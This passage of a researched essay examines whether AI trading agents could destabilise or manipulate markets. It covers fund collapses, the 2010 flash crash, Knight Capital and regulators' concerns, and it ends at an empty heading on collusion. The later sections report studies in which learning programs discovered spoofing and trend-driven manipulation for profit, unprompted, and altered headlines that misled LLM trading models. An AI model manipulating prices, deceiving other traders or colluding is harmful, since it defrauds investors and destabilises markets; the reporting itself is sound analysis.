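Barton and colleagues found that two sets of agents with identical instructions could end about $3,500 apart. Starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a small profit into a loss. A serious test would therefore need to run multiple copies of each agent and compare them with a fair baseline. One option is a program that trades the same amounts as the agent, at the same times and costs, but picks its assets at random. This would extend Wang's comparison with random shares.

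How long the test takes depends on the agent's average annual advantage over its twin, divided by the volatility of that advantage. If this ratio is *r*, and the agent trades in *k* markets whose results are unrelated, the number of years needed to distinguish the advantage from luck is roughly:

Years ≈ 4 / (k × r²)

Suppose an agent beats its twin by 5 percentage points a year and the difference has a volatility of 5%, so *r* is 1. The test takes four years in one market but only one year across four unrelated markets, which is short enough to finish before the model is obsolete. Comparing the agent with a share index instead could raise the volatility of the difference to 20%, and the test in one market would then take 64 years. Extra copies of the agent in the same market don't count as extra markets, because they tend to make the same trades.

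Small advantages are much harder to detect. If the agent were only one point a year better than its twin, the test in four markets would take 25 years. A test of reasonable length could therefore detect a large advantage, but it couldn't rule out a small one.

To find out whether the agents lose money because they lack understanding, researchers would also have to test professional human traders with the same data, costs and limits on leverage. If the professionals beat their random twins and the agents didn't, the agents would be missing something that the market rewards. If neither group did, the agents' results wouldn't be evidence that they lack a world model.

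## What do the collapses of quantitative funds show?

Quantitative funds, which choose their trades with mathematical models, have risked real money for decades, far longer than any language model. Some of the most admired have collapsed or come close. Jacobs (1999) describes the most famous case as the failure of a "seemingly infallible strategy based on arbitrage models". These cases are evidence against AI trading only if the funds failed because their models made bad predictions. If they did, a sceptic could argue that a language model trained on old text has little chance in reflexive markets where models built by Nobel laureates failed.

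### How Long-Term Capital Management made money

John Meriwether started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994, after leading a famous group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. A hedge fund is a private fund that can borrow heavily and sell short. LTCM's partners included Merton and Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for the work behind the Black-Scholes formula.

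LTCM mostly bet that the prices of similar assets would converge. For example, investors pay slightly more for the newest American government bond because it is the easiest to sell. Suppose it costs $100.50 and an almost identical older bond costs $100. The fund sells the new one short and buys the old one. When the government issues a newer bond, the 50-cent difference should disappear, and the fund gains that amount. Changes in interest rates have little effect on this gain because they affect both bonds about equally.

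These differences are so small that the trades are hardly worth making without borrowed money. *Arbitrage*, a chapter of MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes a trade in which LTCM earned $35 million on a $5 billion position. That is only 0.7%, but the fund had put in $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, so it made 28% to 35% on that capital in eight months or less.

Investors in Long-Term Capital Management earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996 and slightly under 20% in 1997, according to the US government's report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). The fund then returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. At the end of August 1998, it had over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital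 it had at the start of the year.

A fund with leverage of 25 to 1 holds $2,500 of assets for every $100 of its own money, so a 4% fall in the assets' value removes all of its equity. Even a 2% fall leaves it with $50 of equity and $2,450 of assets, a ratio of 49 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1, it has to sell $1,200 of assets, nearly half of what it holds. If those sales lower prices by another 1%, it has to sell again.

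### The run on the fund

Other traders had noticed LTCM's profits and copied its strategy. MacKenzie calls the result a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions held by many banks and funds. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed the bank's American arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly, which hurt everyone who held the same ones.

On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble bonds. LTCM had little money there, but frightened investors everywhere bought the safest and most easily sold assets, which LTCM had often sold short. Funds and banks that had lost money in Russia sold other holdings to raise cash. Some banks also required trading desks to reduce their positions once their measured risk passed a limit, and falling prices raised the measured risk.

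LTCM had relied on its bets being nearly unrelated to each other. For *n* equal positions with the same volatility σ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is:

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

LTCM had measured correlations between its positions (ρ) of 0.1 or less and used about 0.3 in its analyses to be safe, but during the crisis they rose to about 0.7. If σ is the volatility of each position, a portfolio of 20 equal positions has a volatility of 0.38σ at a correlation of 0.1, 0.58σ at 0.3, and 0.85σ at 0.7, so even the cautious assumption was much too low. The individual price moves were also far larger than usual. LTCM's risk model implied a volatility of 14.5% a year, or about 4% a month, but the fund lost 44% in August.

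LTCM still had enough cash to keep its positions, which looked more attractive than ever because the price differences had widened. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the loss and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and traders who expected LTCM to have to sell stopped paying normal prices for anything it was thought to own. Bonds that insure against hurricane damage fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely.

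The banks that traded with LTCM made its position worse. The fund had sold them long-term options on share indexes and had to hand over collateral whenever those options rose in price. The options were traded so little that nobody could say exactly what they were worth, and the banks had good reason to choose a high figure because they would keep the collateral if LTCM failed. According to MacKenzie, their high valuations cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

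On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to invest $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal, but no public money went in. The original owners kept about $400 million. Their loss of $4.4 billion since January equalled only about 3.5% of the fund's August assets.

### August 2007

Nine years later, a similar spiral hit funds that traded ordinary shares. From 7 to 9 August 2007, quantitative funds that were supposed to be immune to market swings lost enormous sums, although the American share market rose slightly on the first two of those days. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5% to 30% so far that month.

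The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

w = −(R − Rₘ) / N

For each share, *w* is the size of the position, *R* is yesterday's return, *Rₘ* is the average return of all shares, and *N* is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1%, the strategy buys a share that fell 2% and shorts an equal amount of one that rose 4%. It profits when such differences partly reverse.

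Before trading costs, the strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar strategies. To keep earning what it had in 1998, a fund had to borrow more. Khandani and Lo estimate that by 2006 it needed leverage of about 8 to 1, counting long and short positions together, up from 2 to 1 in 1998. The table shows the strategy's simulated returns at both levels of leverage, and what $100 would have become at 8 to 1.

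| August 2007 | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 | Value of $100 at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.62 |

A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening lost a quarter of its money and missed the rebound. With leverage of 2 to 1, the strategy lost 0.43% over the whole week, which is not unusual.

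Khandani and Lo think the crisis developed as follows:

1. A large fund or bank, probably with losses on mortgage investments, needed cash and quickly closed a portfolio of shares, which are easier to sell than mortgages.
2. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short.
3. Those funds lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.
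4. By Thursday evening the selling had run its course or bargain hunters had arrived, and most prices moved back.

This could have happened even if the forecasts behind the portfolios were right. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one of them closes its portfolio quickly, the others lose money, however good or bad the rule is.

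Their evidence is indirect, as they stress, and Lo may have been sympathetic to quantitative funds because he was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm. But the quick rebound is hard to explain if the strategies had simply stopped working. In a follow-up, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo used five-minute prices and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, seemed to withdraw money starting on 8 August, when other funds needed buyers.

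A milder episode followed in the summer of 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative share funds lost roughly 4% between early June and late July, as heavily shorted shares rose. The losses built up over weeks, without a sudden crash like the one in 2007. Crowding may have contributed, but a rally in poor-quality shares would have hurt each of these funds even if no other fund had made the same trades.

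### What the models got wrong

LTCM made some ordinary forecasting mistakes. It bet on a merger between two technology companies that fell through in August 1998, and it lost money on French bonds. But many of its main bets were sound. Shares in Royal Dutch and Shell were claims on the income of the same oil group, and LTCM bet that Royal Dutch's premium over Shell would shrink. The premium was about 8% in 1997, passed 17% during the crisis, and vanished in 2001.

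Suppose a fund bought $100 of Shell shares and shorted the equivalent Royal Dutch shares at $108. If Shell's price stayed the same, the fund would have been down $9 when Royal Dutch's premium reached 17%, but up $8 by 2001, before financing costs. An investor without debts could have waited for that gain, but a fund with only $4 of its own money behind the trade would have been wiped out long before then.

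The President's Working Group and MacKenzie disagree about how much to blame the models. The Working Group concludes that the models underestimated both the risk and the effect of LTCM's own positions on prices. MacKenzie thinks the models mattered less than people assume, and points out that LTCM's leverage of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 was the same as the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year. He relies heavily on interviews with LTCM's partners and other traders, who had reason to prefer an explanation based on other people's selling. His account also shows that LTCM had anticipated a flight to safe assets, but expected other investors to buy once prices had moved far enough. In 1998 those investors sold instead.

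So the sceptic is partly right. LTCM predicted where prices would end up better than it predicted how other people would behave before they got there. Khandani and Lo similarly criticise the funds in 2007, whose risk models treated volatility as a property of the market when it depended on how many funds held the same shares. These models underweighted the effects of the funds' own trades, which is a real gap in a world model. But much of what they lacked was private information about other funds' holdings and debts, which even a trader with a perfect understanding of human behaviour would have had to guess.

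### Medallion and the funds that nobody hears about

The Medallion fund's record suggests that sophisticated models can succeed in reflexive markets. The fund, run by the mathematician Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies, makes large numbers of short-term trades chosen by statistical models. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the best-known record of its returns, puts them at an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. The fund doesn't publish its accounts, so outsiders can't fully check these figures. Before fees, it had no losing year in that period. A fund with an even chance of a gain each year would have 31 gains in a row about once in two billion attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

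Medallion doesn't seem to need very accurate forecasts. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former leader of the firm that runs the fund, as saying the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each trade wins or loses $1, that is an average gain of 1.5 cents. Over 100 independent trades, luck affects the result far more than such a small advantage does. Over 18,000 trades, the expected gain is $270 and the standard deviation is about $134, so the chance of losing money is about 2%. Trading costs would have to be tiny for this to work.

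Medallion also borrows heavily, so leverage alone doesn't make a fund collapse. But a spiral is less likely at Medallion than at LTCM, because it holds most positions only briefly and its investors are mainly Renaissance's own staff, who are less likely to panic. It also pays out profits to stay at around $10 billion, because larger trades would move prices against it.

Renaissance's funds for outside investors hold shares for longer than its Medallion fund, the most successful quantitative fund known, and have done much worse. In 2020 they lost between about a fifth and a third of their value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76%. Renaissance told clients that its models had hedged too little before the March crash and too much during the recovery. That looks like a genuine forecasting failure. A firm that can predict prices over a few days evidently can't always predict them over several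 months.

All these cases are famous because they are extreme. The Working Group counted between 2,500 and 3,500 hedge funds in mid-1998, and most of those that reported their finances to the futures regulator had assets worth less than twice their capital. LTCM became news because its collapse threatened its creditors. A small fund that forecasts badly and doesn't borrow usually closes without making news, so the well-known failures probably make leverage look more important than it is and leave out many cases of poor prediction. Medallion is the best of thousands, so its returns are weak evidence of what a typical fund can earn.

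The records of funds that haven't failed yet can also be misleading. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble with a 98% chance of winning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million, for an average gain of $78,000. If the rare loss were $6 million, the gamble would lose $22,000 on average, yet 82% of people who played it ten times would win every time. An AI trader with ten good months could likewise be using a strategy that loses money on average.

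### One small agent or a thousand copies

A single AI agent with $10,000, no debts and no outside investors would avoid most of what destroyed LTCM. Nobody could demand collateral from it or withdraw its funding, and its sales would hardly move the price of a large company's shares. It could still lose money when bigger funds sell, as the simulated strategy did even at low leverage, but it could wait for prices to recover. But safe trades would earn it very little. A 0.7% return, like the one on LTCM's $5 billion position, would give it $70. If it borrowed to earn more, it would face the same problem as LTCM. The DXAP agents lost most heavily when the exchange closed their leveraged positions, which suggests that current models handle the risks of borrowing badly.

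Running many copies of the agent also brings back the crowding. Khandani and Lo observe that funds applying similar methods to the same historical data usually make the same bets, and copies of one model have even more in common. In the earlier example of a small company's shares, one trader made $5.50 on a $1,000 short position. By the same rule of thumb, a thousand copies making that trade at once would move the price by 4.6% and lose about $39,000 in total.

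Copies of an AI system might coordinate better than rival funds do. Khandani and Lo note that fund managers would all be safer if they borrowed less, but each can earn more by borrowing while the others limit their own borrowing. Copies that share one owner and one goal don't have this conflict, so they could limit their total position and take turns selling. They would need to know what the others hold and act before their lenders did. Once an exchange starts closing leveraged positions automatically, it sells for all of them at once.

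## How can automated traders cause a crash without intending to?

Automated trading has made prices collapse in several ways, including forced selling by an exchange, even when most of the programs involved worked as designed. The best-documented case happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and lasted about half an hour.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had already fallen by about 4% that day, amid worries about Greek government debt. An investment company with large shareholdings wanted protection against further falls, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini follows the S&P 500 index, and its seller gains when the index falls. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company used a program to make the sale, though it could have managed it itself or handed it to a broker. The program sold at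 a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The main official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of the American regulators for futures and for shares. It notes that the same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, but over more than five hours and with a method that took price and time into account. In May the program finished selling in about 20 minutes. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long.

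| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling, and high-frequency traders buy some of the contracts. |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, start to sell them. The futures price falls 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
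| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in E-minis for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, buyers return, and the price soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The regulators compare the trading at 2:45 to a game of hot potato. This trading was dangerous because the selling program sold more when volume was high, as though high volume meant that the market could absorb more contracts. The program could not distinguish new buyers from the same few firms trading with each other. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *m* times in the next minute, and it sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in response. If *m* is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 further sales and the effect dies out. If *m* is 12 or more, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling speeds up by itself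 until the order is complete. The real market was less regular than this example.

Genuine buyers were disappearing, and just before the pause the standing offers to buy E-minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong. With those firms' offers gone, the only offers left for some orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

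### Who caused it?

According to the regulators' report, the selling program was the trigger, and the high-frequency traders' reaction helped turn heavy selling into a crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six kinds of trader and classified only 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 traded the same way during the collapse as they had on the calmer days. They bought a little, reached the small limit they were willing to hold, and sold again.

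This makes it hard to blame the crash on a malfunction, or on high-frequency trading alone, since the same behaviour had done no visible harm earlier in the week. The team's wording has changed between versions. In 2011 they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014 they argued that these traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the abstract of the published article, they report only that these traders' pattern did not change. Kirilenko worked at the futures regulator, so his team's agreement with the official report isn't fully independent support for it.

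CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, objected that the company's sales made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while its program was running. But the second figure mostly reflects how the company had set the program, and much of the volume was hot potato trading. A better comparison is with the net sales of all investors who were reducing their holdings, which came to over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. The program sold about 35,000 of these, so it contributed a great deal to the selling pressure, but more than half of the pressure came from other sellers.

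Others have looked for causes outside the selling program. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that the trading that normally keeps E-minis in line with a fund tracking the same index broke down around the time of the crash, which cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere. American prosecutors later blamed part of the imbalance on spoofing by a London trader, Navinder Sarao. These explanations are compatible, and nobody can test whether prices would have crashed without the large order.

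### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, did most of its damage to the firm itself. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, it happened as follows:

1. Knight installed new trading code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. That function was still on the eighth server, although Knight had stopped using it in 2003.
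3. When the market opened, customers' orders that reached this server activated the old function. It broke each order into smaller ones and kept sending them, because the part that counted completed trades no longer worked with it.
4. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then made the same mistake.

Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting rid of these positions brought its loss to more than $460 million, about 7% of their combined value. Knight needed emergency funding within days, and a rival took it over the following year. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

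### The crypto cascade of 10 October 2025

The fall in crypto prices on 10 October 2025 began when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and traders sold risky assets. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value within hours, and many smaller coins lost more than half. Over 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

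Forced closing can turn a small fall into a large one. Suppose a coin costs $100, and three groups of traders have bought it with leverage of 20, 10 and 5. Their deposits run out when the price reaches $95, $90 and $80, and the exchange then sells their coins. Each group's sale lowers the price by another $8. If bad news lowers the price to $96, the exchange doesn't sell any of their coins. If the news lowers it to $95, the exchange sells the first group's coins and the price falls to $87. That triggers the second group's sale, which lowers the price to $79, and then the third's, which lowers it to $71, $25 less than if the news had lowered the price only to $96.

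The exchanges' rules added to the losses. On Binance, the largest exchange, many traders had used a token called USDe as collateral. Binance valued this collateral at the price on its own market, where USDe fell to about 65 cents while staying close to its intended value of a dollar elsewhere. Binance later paid around $283 million in compensation. On some exchanges, including Hyperliquid, the losing traders' deposits couldn't cover what they owed, so the exchanges closed profitable positions on the other side. Some traders who had correctly bet on a fall therefore lost part of their gain, and those using that bet to protect other holdings lost the protection.

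### Moving a price and profiting from it

None of these systems needed to understand the market to move it. The program in 2010 followed one rule about volume, and Knight's old function didn't track that it had already bought the shares. Profiting from a price move is harder than causing one. Suppose an agent sells 1,000 shares short, and every 100 shares sold or bought moves the price by one cent. It sells at prices from $10.00 down to $9.90, for an average of $9.95. Its profit or loss when it buys the shares back depends on what other traders do in the meantime.

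| Other traders' reaction | Price before buying back | Average price paid | Profit before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.90 | $9.95 | 0 |
| They panic and sell 2,000 shares | $9.70 | $9.75 | $200 |
| They see a bargain and buy 500 shares | $9.95 | $10.00 | −$50 |

If other traders don't react, the agent's purchases undo its sales, and it loses the spread and fees. To make money, it has to get lucky or predict their reaction, which requires a model of how they trade. Knight had no plan for buying back, and it paid others to take its positions. The traders whose forced sales drove down crypto prices lost their deposits. The investment company in 2010 was only trying to protect its shares, but it probably got worse prices than if it had sold more slowly. But one Hyperliquid account that had bet heavily against crypto shortly before the tariff announcement reportedly made well over $100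 million. It isn't known whether its owner had inside information or was lucky.

These cases were accidents, so it's not surprising that they were unprofitable. Someone who profited from causing a crash on purpose would try to hide it. Still, the accidents weaken the first premise of the sceptic's argument, that an agent must be able to predict the results of its actions to do serious harm. In 2010 and 2012, the programs did harm partly because they couldn't predict those results. But the harm was mostly temporary or fell on the program's owner, and an agent that loses money every time it disturbs a market will soon run out of money to trade with.

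### Circuit breakers and limits on orders

In 2010 the price began to recover after trading paused for only five seconds. A pause gives slower buyers time to notice that something is cheap, and American regulators have since added rules based on this idea. A large company's shares now normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day. Trading stopped under the 7% rule four times in March 2020.

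Trading pauses can also do damage. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the breaker halted trading. Crypto has no market-wide circuit breaker, because coins trade around the clock on many separate exchanges.

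Regulators also require brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, a rule that was already in force when Knight's software failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million. An enforced limit would work on an AI agent whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. The DXAP agents described earlier could state how close they were to liquidation but then traded as before, which suggests that warning an agent is not a substitute for an enforced limit.

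### What central banks fear from similar agents

Central banks now worry about many agents built on a few similar models. Correlation matters here for the same reason it did with LTCM's bets. If 10,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 of a share and their decisions are unrelated, most purchases and sales cancel out, leaving a net order of typically about $100,000. At a correlation of only 0.1, the net order is about $3.2 million, and if all the agents decide alike, it is $10 million. Agents too small to move prices individually can therefore move them together, even if they agree only slightly more often than chance.

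In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Without announcing a plan, she asked whether markets need an emergency stop, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or halt trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

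The Bank had reason to show that it was working on the problem, because Members of Parliament had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. It rejected the accusation in a letter that Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). As part of that work, in Project Logos, the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements put language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which features of their design lead to herding. A simulation lets researchers change one feature at a time, which real markets don't allow, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated traders are.

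Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that neural networks used for trading could learn to amplify a shock (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He was more worried in his speech of 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents*, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Five days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of herding and of self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

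The evidence for these fears varies widely. Crowded trades in August 2007 and disappearing buyers in 2010 are both documented, though the programs then were much simpler than language models. The DX Terminal Pro agents, which do use language models, also herded while trading real money, but in a tiny market with unusual rules. The Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that agents might learn to cause a crisis because crises are profitable, as quoted in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. That claim rests on theory and simulation, and no known crash has had this cause. The fear of learned collusion also rests on theory and simulation.

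Firms are adopting AI agents quickly, but mostly not to trade on their own. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank and Britain's financial regulator had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These firms may not be typical of the industry.

An emergency stop would be harder to design for this kind of market than for the one in 2010. If most firms offering to buy shares also relied on AI agents, switching off the agents would remove buyers as well as sellers, and prices could fall further when trading resumed. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them if the agents fail. His argument is theoretical. He expects agents to learn how people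 think and respond, while people remain unable to predict the agents.

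## Can an AI manipulate prices, and must it understand the market to do so?

A trader's purchases tend to raise the price and their sales tend to lower it again, so a manipulator needs other traders to help move the price. How much the manipulator has to know about those traders depends on the method. In several experiments, programs learned to manipulate simulated markets without being given a description of them.

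### Three kinds of manipulation

The economists Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation by action, by information and by trading.

Manipulation by action means changing what a company is worth, or seems to be worth. In 1901 managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its shares short and then closed its mills. The price fell from about $60 to about $40, and the managers bought the shares back and reopened the mills. They could easily predict that investors would dislike the closure, but the scheme depended on their control of the mills. An AI would similarly need control of something traders care about, such as a company's computer systems.

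Information-based manipulation means spreading false reports, which requires knowing what traders will believe. Allen and Gale note that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 banned releasing false information about a firm and banned managers from short selling their own firm's stock.

Manipulation by trading uses only buying and selling. Allen and Gale prove that it can be profitable even when every other trader is rational, provided investors think the manipulator might know something. For example, someone quietly buys 1,000 shares worth $10 each, at an average price of $10.05. Other investors notice the purchases but don't know the reason for them. If one such buyer in four has learned of good news that makes the share worth $12, investors will pay 0.25 × $12 + 0.75 × $10, or $10.50. A buyer who knew nothing can now sell at around $10.45 and make about $400. This only works if informed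 buyers sometimes sell early too, since otherwise selling would give the manipulator away.

There is some evidence that such schemes work in practice. *Stock Market Manipulation on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange*, by Gerace, Chew and colleagues, examined 40 cases of manipulation from 1996 to 2009 and found that the manipulators raised prices and sold their holdings. But the regulator had successfully prosecuted all 40, so these cases don't show how often manipulators fail or escape notice.

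### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell 0.98%, and the S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil prices and bond yields also dropped briefly. The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12 p.m. According to *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013), a news story reposted on a blog, the market fell between 1:07 and 1:10 and fully recovered at 1:17.

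The hackers needed to know that traders trust the Associated Press and that news of an attack on the president would frighten them. Any current language model can state both facts. Getting into the account was harder, and according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), it followed phishing attempts on the agency's network.

A small trader would not have made much from the fall. Someone who had bet $10,000 against the Dow beforehand and closed the bet at the bottom would have gained $98 before costs, or $1,960 with 20-to-1 leverage. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hack, and no evidence has emerged that the group traded on it.

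Programs that read the news may be easier to fool than people. Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov of the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading models that used language models to judge headlines. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports that all ten made money over 14 months. But all ten also misjudged headlines after the researchers altered them in ways human readers would barely notice. In the worst case, altering the news about one share on one day lowered a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. That is the victim's loss, and an attacker might gain much less.

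### Spoofing

A spoofer misleads traders by placing large orders it plans to cancel. If the order book contains offers to buy 500 contracts and to sell 500, an extra order to sell 2,000 makes supply look five times as large as demand. Programs that forecast prices from this imbalance lower their own offers. The spoofer buys from them at the lower price and cancels the large order.

Navinder Sarao did this with E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. Over five years he used a program he had designed, according to The National, and he made nearly a million dollars on the day of the 2010 crash, according to The London Economic. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit almost $13 million, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The court could in theory have jailed him for decades, but he had helped the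 government catch other spoofers, and in 2020 the judge gave him a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Prosecutors and defence lawyers both said Sarao spotted numerical patterns in a split second and treated trading as a video game. That suggests a spoofer needs a good sense of how the order book reacts, but not much knowledge of the companies in the index.

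Wang and Wellman built a simulated market in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* to study which traders would be misled by spoofing. Fake orders misled traders who used the order book to predict prices, but not those who ignored it and made offers based on their own estimate of the asset's value. In a later study with the same main title, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) let traders choose between the two strategies. Many still chose to use the order book, because it usually contains useful information. These traders made prices more accurate when nobody was spoofing, but they also made the market vulnerable to spoofing.

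The spoofers in those simulations followed rules that people had written. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also began with one, which traded against 1,000 ordinary traders and 10 fast programs that forecast prices from the order book. The fake orders cost the fast programs money, and larger ones worked better up to a limit. The researcher then replaced the spoofer with a program that used reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned a reward, in this case profit. This program discovered spoofing even though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

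Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, worked out the conditions under which a learning algorithm would come to manipulate an order book, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour such manipulation. This doesn't show that any program on Nasdaq has done so.

### Manipulation by trial and error

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, went further and gave an agent no strategy. The agent was just a list of 800 actions, each either buying one share, selling one share or doing nothing. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, started with 10,000 random lists and ran each one in a simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable, replaced most of the others with mixtures of those 400, made random changes, and repeated the process for 1,500 generations, or 15 million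 simulations in total.

The winning list began by buying heavily, which raised the price. Other traders joined in, so the price kept rising after the agent had slowed its purchases, and the agent then sold at a profit. The market's 900 other traders formed their expectations as follows:

Expected return = [w₁ × ln(value / price) + w₂ × ln(price / earlier price) + w₃ × noise] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Mizuta drew w₁ and w₃ at random between 0 and 1, but w₂, the weight on the recent trend, between 0 and 100. If a share worth $100 has just risen from $100.50 to $101 and the noise is zero, a trader with the average weights (0.5, 50 and 0.5) expects a further rise of about 0.48%, although the share is already overpriced. Mizuta's market reproduces two statistical features of real prices, but traders who weight trends this heavily are very easy to manipulate. The agent also paid no trading costs and faced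 the same sequence of random events in every run. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, which is enough to show that manipulation can emerge but not how often it would.

The list of actions didn't respond to prices, so it can't have contained a model of the other traders. Fifteen million practice runs substituted for an understanding of the market. Nobody can practice like this in a real share market, where each day happens once and failed attempts lose money. An agent would need a realistic simulator, and whoever builds one has to know how traders react.

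The agent learned to manipulate only because its orders moved the price. When Mizuta set the prices in advance, as in a backtest, the agent instead bought shares for less than they were worth. Developers who train an agent only on past prices are therefore unlikely to produce a manipulator by accident, but an agent that keeps learning while it trades could still become one.

### Programs that learn to collude

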